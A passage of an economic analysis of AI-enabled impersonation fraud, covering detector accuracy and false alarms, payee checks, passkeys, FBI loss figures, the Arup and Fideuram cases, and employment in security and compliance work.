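A click or a password is only one step toward stealing money. The impostor still has to get a payment through and collect it, and these trials didn't measure how often that works or what it costs. The results suggest that making contact and gaining trust have become much cheaper, but the cost of a completed fraud has probably fallen less.

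### Detectors and false alarms

Software can recognize many fakes that people miss. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5 percent of the time on the recordings in their game. It caught only 83.7 percent of voices from a newer type of system, built like the language models behind chatbots. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people and detectors tended to fail on the same kinds of fake. If that is common, having a person listen to calls that software has passed may catch few additional fakes.

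These figures come from research recordings. Detectors are usually less accurate on recordings made by a generator that was missing from their training data, or altered by compression. Many also work on finished recordings, as Barrington and colleagues point out, while a clerk needs an answer during the call.

Two tests of email detection gave very different results. Heiding and colleagues had the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet examine 381 emails. It caught 97 percent of the malicious ones, including every AI-written one, and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, a detector that wrongly flags 15 percent of legitimate emails would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none. Another model, GPT-4o, caught only 15 percent of the AI-written emails aimed at real people. When Czybik and colleagues ran their phishing emails through the university's commercial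 filter, it flagged 1 out of 3,949.

Because fraud is rare, even a detector that seldom flags honest calls can raise many false alarms for each fraud it catches. Suppose that one call in 10,000 is fraudulent, and that a detector catches 95 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest calls. In 10,000 calls, it catches 0.95 frauds on average and flags about 100 honest callers, which is about 105 false alarms for each fraud caught. If it flagged 5.5 percent of honest calls, there would be about 580 false alarms for each fraud caught. Staff who see that many false alarms may well start ignoring the detector.

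The detector can still be useful. If every alarm leads to a $15 callback, the first detector leads to about $1,600 in callbacks per fraud caught, compared with about $150,000 if everyone is called back. The detector is worth using against a $50,000 fraud, but neither approach is worth it for a $1,000 fraud.

A good detector could eliminate most of the clerk's callbacks. In the earlier example, one of her thousand calls came from an impostor, and calling everyone back cost $15,000 and left an expected loss of $400. With the detector above, she would call back only about 11 people, and the callbacks and remaining losses would total about $2,500, not counting the price of the software. The saving would disappear if the detector caught fewer than about 63 percent of the frauds. An impostor who can try several voice generators will look for one it misses. How much AI impersonation adds to the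 cost of checking therefore depends heavily on how well detectors work against people trying to beat them, which the tests on research recordings don't measure.

Screening every message also means paying to examine honest ones. Heiding and colleagues put the cost at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails. At their middle estimate of $1.72 stolen per AI-written email, a perfect detector that cost $3 per 1,000 would pay for itself only if at least one email in about 570 were such an attack. At $9, it would need to be at least one in about 190. Cheaper models would make screening worthwhile at lower rates of attack.

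Some systems keep checking after a customer has logged in. *AI-Based Identity Fraud Detection* (Zhang, Gill and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers and separates checks at login, such as face recognition, from continuous monitoring of how someone uses an account. Monitoring can catch an impostor whose fake face got past the login check. When it detects unusual activity, it suspends access and requires more proof, so an honest customer who behaves unusually has to prove their identity again.

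### Checks that do not require spotting a fake

Of the 116 people who kept their secret from the AI caller in the 2024 phone experiment, 48 put the request off. They offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked for an email to the company's general address, and the AI then hung up. These people didn't have to decide whether the voice was real, just as a clerk doesn't when she calls a supplier back on a number she already has.

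Payee-name checks also work however good the fake is. Before a transfer goes out, the payer's bank checks whether the name the payer entered matches the name on the receiving account. British banks began offering this in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to do so since October 2025. If the fake bookkeeper gives the clerk an account in someone else's name, the bank warns the clerk about the mismatch. The check costs very little per payment once banks have built the system. Honest firms that trade under another name can also trigger a warning. The check fails if the impostor has opened an account in the supplier's name or persuades the clerk to ignore the warning.

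Chip cards are the best-known case of fraud moving elsewhere. The chip produces a new code for each purchase, so copying the card's data isn't enough to make a working duplicate. Counterfeit fraud in shops fell after Britain and the United States introduced chips, but thieves turned to online purchases, where they needed only the details printed on the card. A fall in one kind of fraud therefore overstates what a check has achieved. If chips prevent $100 million of fraud in shops and online fraud rises by $60 million as a result, victims are only $40 million better off, and online shops must start paying for their own checks. Car thieves in Mexico moved much less when Ford advertised its hidden transmitters, perhaps because starting to steal cars in another state is harder than typing a card number into a website.

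Passkeys protect against many of the emails in the phishing trials. A passkey replaces the password with a secret key on the user's phone or computer, which the device uses only with the genuine website. Someone who follows a convincing link to a fake login page has no password to type in, and the passkey doesn't work there. Passkeys can't stop a clerk from sending money to the wrong account. Impostors can also claim to have lost their phone and ask the company to let them in some other way, so the company's help desk needs identity checks as strict as those on its login page.

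The recommendations from Czybik's team are consistent with this. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the team work, organizations should assume that personalized phishing will compromise some accounts, and limit what an intruder can do with a compromised account.

A national digital identity lets many organizations rely on one careful check. The state verifies a person once and issues a digital credential that the person can show to a bank or landlord. The EU's 2024 identity regulation requires member states to offer residents a digital wallet for such credentials by the end of 2026. People can use the wallet to prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing the rest of the credential. It is too early to measure the effect on fraud.

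If a person opens ten accounts and each company spends $5 checking documents, the total is $50. If the state instead did one $20 check, followed by ten digital checks at 10 cents each, the total would be $21. But an impostor who fools the state once can then fool all ten companies, so it makes sense to spend much more on that one check.

### Proving that someone is a person

Many online services need to know that one fraudster isn't running thousands of accounts, but they don't need to know users' names. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials for this purpose in 2024. A credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person only one credential, and the cryptography prevents websites from linking a person's accounts to each other.

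The system needs an issuer that can tell whether an applicant is a real person and whether they have applied before. The issuer would probably have to meet people in person or rely on official documents, since AI can fake what an applicant submits online. The system also needs a way to replace lost credentials without giving anyone two, and a way to cancel stolen ones. People may also sell or lend their credentials, and protecting their privacy makes this harder to detect.

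A personhood credential wouldn't help the clerk, because a human impostor can have one too. But it could make large-scale fraud more expensive. Suppose a fraudster can rent someone's credential for $20 and use it for ten attempts before the service blocks it. That adds $2 to each attempt, about five times the 39 cents that the automated phone call cost. The added cost would matter most to frauds that depend on thousands of cheap attempts, and very little to someone planning a single $1 million theft.

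### Cheaper checks and the people they shut out

AI also lowers the cost of some checks. It can screen emails for less than a cent each, read identity documents and compare an invoice with earlier ones. It could also make the clerk's callbacks. If an AI call to the supplier's listed number costs 39 cents, as in the 2024 experiment, a callback would cost about $7.90 instead of $15, and nearly all of that would pay for the time of the person who answers. Passkeys, wallets and digital signatures already cost almost nothing per use, but people still have to enroll users and help those who lose access.

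Identity checks are also far harder for some people than for others. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma, 2026) examines how blind and low-vision people in the United States prove their identity to government services, based on 219 Reddit posts and interviews with 16 people (13 in parts of the paper). Many online checks ask users to photograph an identity card or line up their face with a frame on the screen. One participant lost access to his Social Security account because the system kept rejecting his photos without a usable explanation. Others had to start again whenever they left the page to get a one-time code from their email.

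Some participants got around these obstacles by letting helpers see their documents, or by saying their Social Security numbers aloud in a waiting room because they couldn't read the terminal. A check designed to be strict can therefore expose people to the identity theft it is supposed to prevent. The sample is small and limited to people who volunteered or posted, so it can't show how many people this affects.

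The phone was often the easiest channel for these users, but voice cloning threatens it most. In early 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that it would stop verifying identity by phone for many services and require people to use its website or visit an office. After protests it exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare. For people who can't use the website, visiting an office can be very expensive. One Reddit user reported going 12 times, a 45-minute drive each way, without resolving the problem. Valued at $45 an hour, those 18 hours of driving come to about $810.

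Better design would remove some of these difficulties. One participant could use Apple's Face ID without help because it guides the user into position with sounds and vibrations. The face check from ID.me, which verifies identities for government agencies, relied on visual cues instead. Several participants wanted a credential they could reuse instead of submitting the same documents repeatedly. Another had successfully shown his documents to a trained employee on a video call, but companies rarely offered this option.

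Human help of this kind can be inexpensive if few people need it. If 2 percent of a million applicants can't complete an automated check and each needs half an hour with an employee, at $45 an hour the help costs $450,000, or 45 cents per applicant. But impostors who fail the automated check will ask for the same help, so the employee has to check documents as carefully as the software does. The employee also has to do this over video, where a face is no longer good evidence of identity.

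## Recorded losses from AI impersonation

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the first to count AI-related complaints separately, is the best official source on losses from AI-assisted crime. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where victims report online crime, received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2 percent of all 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3 percent of the $20.877 billion in total losses. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. People aged 60 and over filed 14 percent of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39 percent of the losses.

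| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family emergency | 626 | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
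| Employment | 691 | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI total. The FBI says criminals use AI to hold thousands of different conversations with possible victims and to make videos in which celebrities or executives seem to endorse an investment.

The fake bookkeeper's call falls under business email compromise, in which someone poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to get a payment sent to the wrong account. Despite its name, the category includes fraud by phone and video. AI-related cases account for only 1 percent of the category's losses. Calls that imitate a relative in distress, probably the best-known use of voice cloning, cost victims a little over $5 million.

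The breakdown by type covers 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves about 8,900 complaints and $95 million unassigned. Even if all the unassigned money belonged to business email compromise, AI's share of losses in that category would be only about 4 percent.

### What makes a complaint AI-related

A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to artificial intelligence, even without evidence that the criminals used any. A complaint from someone who suspects that a voice was cloned would qualify. So would one about a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading software, even if a person wrote every message. Such funds could inflate the investment figure in particular, but the published tables don't show by how much.

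Many other complaints probably don't mention AI because the victim never noticed it. Listeners in the voice-cloning experiment usually mistook a clone for the real speaker, and few victims have a recording they could examine later. A well-written email contains even fewer signs of AI. The FBI notes that total investment losses exceeded $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap between total losses and those reported as involving AI would look the same if most investment frauds had not used AI.

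Some frauds that used AI would have succeeded without it, so even a perfect count of AI-assisted frauds wouldn't measure the losses AI caused. Suppose criminals took $1 billion using AI-written messages, which worked 10 percent of the time, and generic messages would have worked 4 percent of the time. Those were the click rates in the large university phishing trial. If the criminals would otherwise have sent the same number of generic messages, AI caused $600 million of the loss. Hand-written messages got 24 percent of recipients to click. If the criminals would otherwise have written by hand, AI made each message less effective and raised losses only if it let them send more than 2.4 times as many.

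The $893 million is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the losses that AI caused.

### Adjusting for unreported fraud

Many victims never tell the authorities. The July update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) tries to correct for this by multiplying the FBI's totals by 7.1. The resulting estimates are that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud.

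The multiplier comes from a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of 51,200 adults, in which 14 percent of financial fraud victims, or about one in seven, had reported the crime to the authorities. The true number of frauds would then be about seven times the reported number. The Consumer Federation of America says it assumes the same ratio holds for dollars lost, but acknowledges that people may be more likely to report large losses.

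Estimating total losses from the share of frauds reported can greatly overstate them if victims report large losses more often than small ones. For example, if six victims lose $500 each and don't report it, and a seventh loses $20,000 and does, only 14 percent of the frauds are on record, but 87 percent of the money is. The true loss is $23,000, but multiplying the reported loss by 7.1 to account for the unreported frauds gives $142,000.

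There is some evidence that reported frauds are larger than unreported ones. Losses reported to the FBI's IC3 averaged $20,699 per complaint in 2025. The Consumer Federation of America cites a 2024 survey by IPX1031, a financial services company, in which victims lost an average of $1,600 per incident. The two sources don't cover exactly the same frauds, but a thirteenfold gap is hard to explain if large and small losses are equally likely to be reported to the FBI.

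The estimate also depends heavily on which survey supplies the reporting rate. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, 26 percent of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack said they had contacted law enforcement. Using that rate would reduce the total to about $80 billion and the AI portion to $3.4 billion. Federal Trade Commission research found that only 2.6 percent of victims complained to a government agency, which would imply a total of $803 billion, with $34 billion from AI. The larger total is hard to believe because it would equal about 2.7 percent of American output. This suggests that the share of victims who report a loss is not a reliable measure of the share of dollars reported.

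The Consumer Federation of America calls its estimate conservative because several other studies found lower reporting rates. The estimate is conservative for the number of frauds, but not for the money lost. The survey also asked individuals about fraud against themselves, while the FBI's total includes losses by companies, which have different reasons for reporting. A company may keep quiet to protect its reputation, or report within hours to try to freeze a transfer.

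The adjustment multiplies every figure by the same number, so AI's share of the fraud stays at 4.3 percent. It corrects for victims who don't report the fraud, but not for those who report it without knowing that AI was involved.

### Deloitte's forecast for 2027

In 2024, Deloitte's Center for Financial Services forecast that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion in losses of every kind that IC3 recorded that year, so the $40 billion is best read as a forecast for fraud in general. People often quote it as the cost of AI fraud.

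The 2027 figure is about 45 times the FBI's figure for AI-related losses in 2025. Most of the difference comes from what each figure includes, since all reported losses in 2025 were already 23 times the AI-related ones. Growth between 2025 and 2027 would account for the remaining factor of about two.

| Figure | Amount | What it includes | How it was built |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, AI-related | $893 million | Reported losses in 2025 where the complaint refers to AI | Sum of complaints |
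| Consumer Federation of America, AI-enabled | $6.3 billion | The same, plus assumed unreported losses | $893 million × 7.1 |
| FBI, total | $20.9 billion | All reported losses in 2025 | Sum of complaints |
| Deloitte | $40 billion | American fraud losses in 2027 | Growth from $12.3 billion in 2023 |
| Consumer Federation of America, total | $148.2 billion | All reported losses in 2025, plus assumed unreported losses | $20.9 billion × 7.1 |

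Deloitte's forecast implies growth of about 34 percent a year, which would have brought losses to about $22 billion in 2025. The actual total was only slightly lower, but this is weak evidence that AI is driving the increase, because losses were growing faster before the current tools became common. The losses recorded by the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or 57 percent a year, and then by 27 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. AI may have kept growth from slowing further, but nothing in the annual totals alone suggests that a new technology had arrived.

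### The Arup video call

The Hong Kong video meeting described earlier cost Arup, a British engineering firm, HK$200 million, or about $25 million. AI appears to have made a difference. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which recalls the case, the employee was suspicious when he first received a message about a confidential transaction. He then joined a video conference in which the finance chief appeared to confirm the request.

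Arup confirmed in May 2024 that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Hong Kong police said that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance, and that the people on screen did not really interact with the employee. The evidence that AI played a part is good, since both Arup and the police have described it publicly. It is less certain that the meeting overcame the employee's doubts, because that account presumably comes from the employee, who had reason to stress how convincing the meeting was.

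The fake video was a recording, so it couldn't have responded to an unexpected question. A call to the finance chief's known number would have exposed the fraud however good the video was.

### The transfers from Fideuram

The theft from Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, was more than four times as large, and AI's role in it is less clear. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) retells the events from a Milan court's seizure order. On February 23, 2026, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the group's chief executive, who asked for help with an urgent, secret purchase of a foreign bank. The chairman didn't know the number, but the message's familiar tone and references persuaded him.

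An impostor posing as a partner at a well-known law firm then sent a confidentiality agreement, a power of attorney that the group's management appeared to have signed, and eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead. Meanwhile, someone posing as Fideuram's chief executive messaged the bank's head of finance on WhatsApp, telling him to expect a confidential request from the chairman. When the request came, it seemed to confirm the message. Requiring a second person to approve a payment gives little protection if the impostor has already reached that person.

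Fideuram sent €95.18 million in eleven transfers over three days. On the third day, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money warned Fideuram that the payments looked suspicious. Fideuram recovered €42.6 million from Hong Kong, and the authorities froze €13.1 million in Portugal. That leaves about €39.5 million missing, which matches the figure in La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai*. Other news reports put it at €36 million. The same theft can therefore be recorded as a loss of €95 million or less than half that, depending on whether the record counts the money sent or the money still missing.

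The person who phoned posing as the lawyer reportedly used a cloned voice. The chairman knew the real lawyer personally, and Il Post, relying on a reconstruction by the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, writes that the caller sounded just like him. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), two unnamed people familiar with the matter said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Both banks declined to comment. Neither news report cites a recording or a technical examination of the call, so a cloned voice is likely but not established.

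Even if the voice was a clone, the fraud may not have depended on it. The chairman had already received a persuasive text message, and the forged documents and the message to his colleague would have supported the story without any call. The story was also an old one. Williams describes an earlier ring that posed as executives and persuaded employees to wire money for secret takeovers, and one of its members received an American prison sentence in 2018. But hearing someone he knew may have kept the chairman from calling the group's chief executive himself. If someone reported this case to IC3 and mentioned the cloned voice, the entire loss would count as AI-related.

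### Official figures outside the United States

Milan prosecutors are investigating two more bank thefts that appear to have involved cloned voices, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026). In one, a bank manager authorized payments of about €24 million in May 2026, and the money moved through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain before investigators recovered part of it in Barcelona. The other cost a smaller bank about €2 million. The prosecutors have not linked the three cases.

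These cases total about €121 million, or roughly $138 million at the exchange rate Reuters used for Fideuram. That is more than four times the $30 million in losses from AI-related business email compromise that the FBI recorded for the whole United States in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the Italian cases are from 2026, the allegations are unproven, and the total includes money that the banks later recovered. But it suggests that either the FBI's figure leaves out a good deal or the United States had no very large theft that year. Arup's loss alone was nearly $30 million. With so few large cases, one more or one fewer can double or halve a national total, so a sudden change from one year to the next may mean very little.

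The public also learns of these thefts late. Fideuram's chairman resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and the bank gave no further explanation. The theft became public only in September, although the bank had alerted the authorities within days. Earlier disclosure could have warned other banks.

Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre put losses from scams of every kind at A$2.03 billion in 2024, 26 percent less than the A$2.74 billion lost in 2023. Losses fell even though Australian victims faced the same AI tools as everyone else. The government had set up the centre in 2023 so that banks, phone companies and agencies could share information and block scams sooner. The timing is consistent with better defense reducing losses, though other things may have contributed.

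### Losses as evidence about defense spending

The FBI's AI figure is 0.003 percent of the economy's $30 trillion annual output, and the Consumer Federation of America's is 0.02 percent. As the callback example showed, losses this small don't limit how much firms and households spend on defense.

The trend in losses is also a poor guide to defense spending, because the two can move in opposite directions. The FBI has only one year of data on AI-related losses, which is too little to show a trend.

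Trends in the older categories are also hard to interpret. From 2024 to 2025, reported losses rose 97 percent for government impersonation, 46 percent for tech support fraud, and only 10 percent for business email compromise, according to the Consumer Federation of America. If AI had made every kind of impersonation easier and nobody had responded, losses from business email compromise should have risen sharply too. Companies may have limited their losses by checking much more, adopting callbacks and second approvals faster than households did. Or AI may have helped criminals less against companies, which often had such checks already. The first explanation implies much more new spending than the second, but telling them apart would require records of what companies do and buy.

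Loss records are useful for showing which checks failed. In both the Arup and Fideuram cases, employees accepted confirmation through a channel the impostors had chosen. A bank that learns of these cases may decide to confirm every large transfer by calling a number it already has, whether or not the voice in the Fideuram case was a clone. If a thousand banks each spend €50,000 a year on these calls, the annual cost is €50 million, more than the amount still missing from Fideuram.

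Bank staff in several countries, along with police and prosecutors, spent time tracing Fideuram's transfers and recovering part of the stolen money. The recovery reduces the bank's net loss by more than €50 million, but the cost of the time these people spent appears only in their employers' ordinary payrolls.

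## How many workers and how much money already go into guarding and checking

Payroll data leave out much of the time people spend on defense, but they are still the best source for how many people guard and check things for a living. The number depends mostly on which jobs one counts. One well-known estimate puts about a quarter of the American labor force in guarding work, while a count limited to security, fraud and compliance jobs comes to 1.5 percent of all jobs.

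### Guard labor in the broad sense

The larger figure comes from *Guard Labor*, a 2004 paper by the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev, who use "guard labor" to mean work that enforces claims and discipline instead of producing goods and services. They count supervisors, police, private guards, court and prison staff, soldiers, and civilians who work for the Defense Department or make military equipment. They also count prisoners and the unemployed.

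Counting the unemployed as guards sounds odd, but it follows from their model of the workplace. A worker chooses how hard to work by comparing two things:

cost of slightly more effort = resulting fall in the chance of losing the job × (value of keeping the job − value of losing it)

An employer can raise the first factor on the right by hiring supervisors who notice slacking. High unemployment raises the second, because anyone who loses a job will take longer to find another. In the model, unemployment therefore partly substitutes for supervision. A later version of the count includes only unemployment above the level that ordinary job changes produce, according to the economics site Econlib (2007). This reasoning doesn't apply to impostors, since unemployment doesn't help a bank recognize a fake caller.

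Guard labor in the United States rose from 6.0 percent of the labor force in 1890 to 26.1 percent in 2002. In 2002, supervisors made up 15.7 percent of the labor force, or three-fifths of all guard labor. The unemployed made up 4.8 percent and the military 1.5 percent. The remaining 4 percent or so were private guards, police, court and prison staff, and prisoners. Nearly half of the guards and police worked for private employers, up from 28 percent in 1890.

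Most of the increase came between 1929 and 1948, when guard labor rose from 6.9 to 18.9 percent of the labor force, 12 points of a total rise of 20. From 1948 to 2002 the share rose by only 7 points. The unemployed accounted for 3.8 points in 1929, so supervisors can't have exceeded 3.1 percent of the labor force then, but by 1948 they had reached 9.8 percent. Some of this jump may come from a change of method. For the years before the war, Bowles and Jayadev used the census category of managers and administrators, while for most later years they used job descriptions from a government dictionary of occupations. They report that the two methods agree closely in later years, but that doesn't show that they would have agreed in 1929.

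The number of supervisors also depends on what counts as supervising. Based on the occupational dictionary, supervisors made up 11.7 percent of the labor force in 1979. In a survey from about the same time, 19.7 percent of people said they directed the work of more than one subordinate, 15.4 percent said they could affect subordinates' pay, promotion or dismissal, and 10.6 percent said they did both. The gap between the highest and lowest figures is 9 points, about twice the combined share of guards, police, court and prison staff, and prisoners in 2002.

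### Whether supervisors are guards

An Econlib article argues against counting supervisors at all. It reasons that if bosses only extracted work from employees without adding to output, a firm could profit by supervising less, and a worker could gain by becoming self-employed. It contrasts Bowles and Jayadev with the economic historian Douglass North, who estimated that processing transactions makes up half of American output, but thought supervisors and similar workers made production more efficient.

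Bowles and Jayadev concede part of this, acknowledging that foremen solve technical and coordination problems as well as monitoring people, and that real jobs mix the two more than their model does. Their example of American trucking bears on the suggestion of becoming one's own boss. Company drivers tended to drive faster than was cheapest for the company, because they didn't pay for the fuel or the wear. Drivers who owned their trucks covered these costs themselves, and they competed well on the routes where this conflict was strongest. In the 1980s trucking companies installed trip recorders, which logged a truck's speed and idle time. Company drivers then slowed down, and owner-drivers lost much of their market share.

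The trucking case gives some support to both sides. Workers went into business for themselves where monitoring was weak, which fits Econlib's view, and monitoring saved fuel. But it saved fuel by enforcing the company's interests against the driver's, which is what Bowles and Jayadev mean by guard labor.

They also argue that firms tend to monitor workers more than is best for society. A firm can get more effort either by monitoring workers or by paying them enough that they fear losing the job. A dollar spent on either is the same expense to the firm, but the higher wage only transfers money to workers, while monitoring uses up supervisors' time that could have gone to other work.

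Nobody has separated supervisors' checking from their other work, which matters more for impersonation than the dispute does. A manager who gives second approval to a payment is verifying, but may spend the rest of the day planning production. Leaving all supervisors out of the baseline would miss these approvals, but adding them all would make it more than ten times too large for this purpose.

Petach and Wilson's *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (2024) finds that guard labor rose from 19.5 percent of the labor force in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017. It defines guard labor as occupations devoted to getting work out of employees ("labor extraction") and counts only people with jobs. Bowles and Jayadev's total for 2002, without prisoners and the unemployed, is roughly one in five, so much of the gap between the two studies probably reflects different definitions. Petach and Wilson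 also compare local labor markets and find more guard labor where incomes are more unequal and fewer workers belong to unions. These patterns fit a theory about discipline at work but provide little evidence about fraud.

Bowles and Jayadev have also published a much smaller count. The news site Quartz reports their figure of 5.2 million Americans who worked as guards, served in the armed forces or made weapons in 2011. That was about 3.4 percent of the labor force. They wrote in 2007 that the guard labor share had risen fourfold since 1890, but in a 2014 article that it had risen fivefold, according to the Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works.

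### Guard labor and trust in different countries

International comparisons of trust and guard labor are too weak to predict how many more guards people would hire if AI impersonation reduced trust. If people who trust each other less hire more guards, countries with low trust should have more guard labor. A reliable pattern of this kind would help in estimating the cost of AI impersonation, because one could calculate the number of extra guards from a predicted fall in trust.

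In 2002, guard labor, which includes supervisors and the unemployed, ranged in rich countries from about a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to over a fifth in Britain and the United States. Supervisors made up 4.4 percent of the labor force in Sweden and about three times that share in the United States. Spain and Greece had high totals mainly because their unemployment rates were more than twice the American rate. Industry mix doesn't explain all such differences. Among manufacturers in five African countries, Zambian firms had about two and a half times as many supervisors per employee as Ghanaian firms, even after Bowles and Jayadev adjusted for industry.

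Bowles and Jayadev later found more guard labor in countries with more income inequality and political conflict, and less in countries with greater political legitimacy (broadly, people's acceptance of the government's right to rule). Legitimacy is a poor stand-in for trust, though, because people can accept their government and still be wary of strangers.

These findings therefore neither support nor refute the claim that less trust means more guards. The 2004 comparison was a poor test of this because it had no international figures for police or private guards and measured guard labor mostly by supervisors and the unemployed. A correlation of −1 would mean that guard labor fell along an exact straight line as trust rose, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. But the comparison covered only about 18 countries, so a measured correlation of 0 would be compatible with a true one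 anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.47.

Even a good comparison might not help with impersonation. A clerk may think most people are honest and still call a supplier back, because she can no longer tell who is on the phone. Impersonation can raise the cost of checking without changing people's answers to surveys about trust.

The 2004 paper reported that guarding had a correlation of 0.91 with income inequality and 0.94 with income polarization, but the graph behind these figures shows only eight countries. Bowles and Jayadev warn that none of their associations establishes a cause. Inequality may lead to more guarding, or powerful employers may produce both. They also note that job counts miss some of the ways countries enforce rules. They suggest that an American kept awake by a neighbor's party is more likely to call the police, while the Swiss may rely more on telling the neighbor.

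### A narrower count

A baseline for spending on verification and defense should start with jobs that involve keeping out intruders, detecting fraud or checking that people follow rules. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists the number of jobs and the average wage in each occupation in May 2025. Multiplying the two gives each occupation's wage bill.

| Occupation | Jobs | Average annual wage | Wage bill |
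|---|---|---|---|
| Security guards | 1,283,470 | $42,470 | $54.5 billion |
| Compliance officers | 417,070 | $88,400 | $36.9 billion |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 324,230 | $80,470 | $26.1 billion |
| Information security analysts | 190,650 | $132,510 | $25.3 billion |
| Financial examiners | 67,830 | $106,240 | $7.2 billion |
| Private detectives and investigators | 35,580 | $60,150 | $2.1 billion |
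| Total | 2,318,830 | $65,580 | $152.1 billion |

These jobs make up 1.5 percent of the 155.5 million in the survey, and their wages equal about 0.5 percent of annual output. If benefits, payroll taxes and office space add an assumed 40 percent, the cost is about $213 billion, or 0.7 percent of output. Without security guards, the totals fall to about a million jobs and $98 billion in wages.

Most of this work has nothing to do with impostors. Security guards patrol buildings and watch for theft, though they also check the credentials of people coming in. Claims adjusters mainly work out what an insurer owes, and only some investigate fraud. Compliance officers may deal with pollution permits or workplace safety. Information security analysts install firewalls, look for weaknesses in networks and plan how to recover from attacks. If workers in all six occupations spent a tenth of their time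 verifying identities and documents, that would equal about 232,000 full-time jobs and $15 billion in wages, or 0.05 percent of output. The tenth is only an illustration, since job titles don't show how people divide their time.

The count also leaves out people who check things as a small part of their work, such as the clerk who calls suppliers back. Suppose the average worker spends five minutes a week on verification, such as confirming an unusual request or entering a login code. At the average wage of $33.54 an hour, all workers' time spent this way over 50 weeks would be worth about $21.7 billion, nearly as much as the wages of all information security analysts.

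### Which of these jobs are growing

The number of security guards, the largest group, has hardly changed. Data USA's *Security guards & gaming surveillance officers* counts 1,001,047 in 2014 and 993,825 in 2024, including people who watch for cheating in casinos. The Bureau's counts are higher because it uses a different measure, but it also expects little growth. In *Security Guards and Gambling Surveillance Officers*, it projects 1,267,100 security guards in 2034, only 5,000 more than in 2024, and says cameras with AI may limit hiring.

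Guard employment has grown faster over some shorter periods. Companies that provide investigation and security services had 948,570 employees in May 2022 and 998,020 a year later, a rise of 5 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The economy was still recovering from the pandemic, and offices, shops and events needed guards again. A new kind of phone fraud is unlikely to have caused this hiring.

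Compliance has grown much more. The number of compliance officers has almost doubled in 15 years, from about 217,000 in 2010, according to government figures. The number of claims adjusters, examiners and investigators rose by about 16 percent over the same period, from 280,000. Most of the growth in compliance probably came from new rules and companies' fear of fines, and much of it predates cheap voice cloning.

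Information security employment is also growing fast. The number of men working full-time as information security analysts rose from 114,000 in 2020 to 190,000 in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve economic database (FRED) series *Employed full time*. The 2024 figure for men alone is higher than the Bureau's estimate of 182,800 for all analysts that year. The two figures can't both be exact, so the household survey behind the FRED series is better evidence that the workforce is growing than of its size. The largest annual increase, from 125,000 in 2022 to 169,000 in 2023, coincides with the spread of generative AI, but a 35 percent rise in one year probably includes some sampling error.

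Official projections don't show a surge in demand. O*NET OnLine's *Texas Employment Trends* includes the Bureau of Labor Statistics' previous national projection of a 29 percent rise in information security analysts, from 182,800 in 2024 to 234,900 in 2034. The Bureau's newer projection, in *Information Security Analysts*, is a 21 percent rise, from 192,900 in 2025 to 233,400 in 2035. The Bureau now expects slightly fewer analysts in 2035 than it had expected a year earlier for 2034. It names increased use of AI and online shopping among the reasons for the growth but doesn't say how much each contributes. Some of the AI-related demand will come from companies that want to protect their own AI systems.

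### Spending beyond these payrolls

Wages for six occupations leave out software, outside services and the checking that people in other jobs do. Estimates of compliance costs show how large that checking can be. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang (2022) combined data on who works at each business with descriptions of each occupation's tasks to estimate how much of the work goes into complying with government rules. Between 2002 and 2014, the average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on this work.

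That percentage of the $10.8 trillion that American employees earned at May 2025 rates would be about $145 billion. This estimate is rough, because the percentage is an average across firms, not across dollars of wages, and is over a decade old. Still, it is four times what compliance officers earn in total. If the proportion is roughly right, people with other job titles do most of the compliance work. Verification probably depends even more on people who don't specialize in it, because almost anyone who answers a phone or pays a bill may have to verify something.

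The government's *Cyber Security Sectoral Analysis 2025* estimated that British firms selling cybersecurity had annual revenue of £13.2 billion, a little under 0.5 percent of national output, and employed about 67,300 people. Revenue had grown by about 12 percent in a year. The industry was already growing quickly before chatbots and voice cloning were widely available. The 2022 edition, which covers that earlier period, put growth at about 14 percent.

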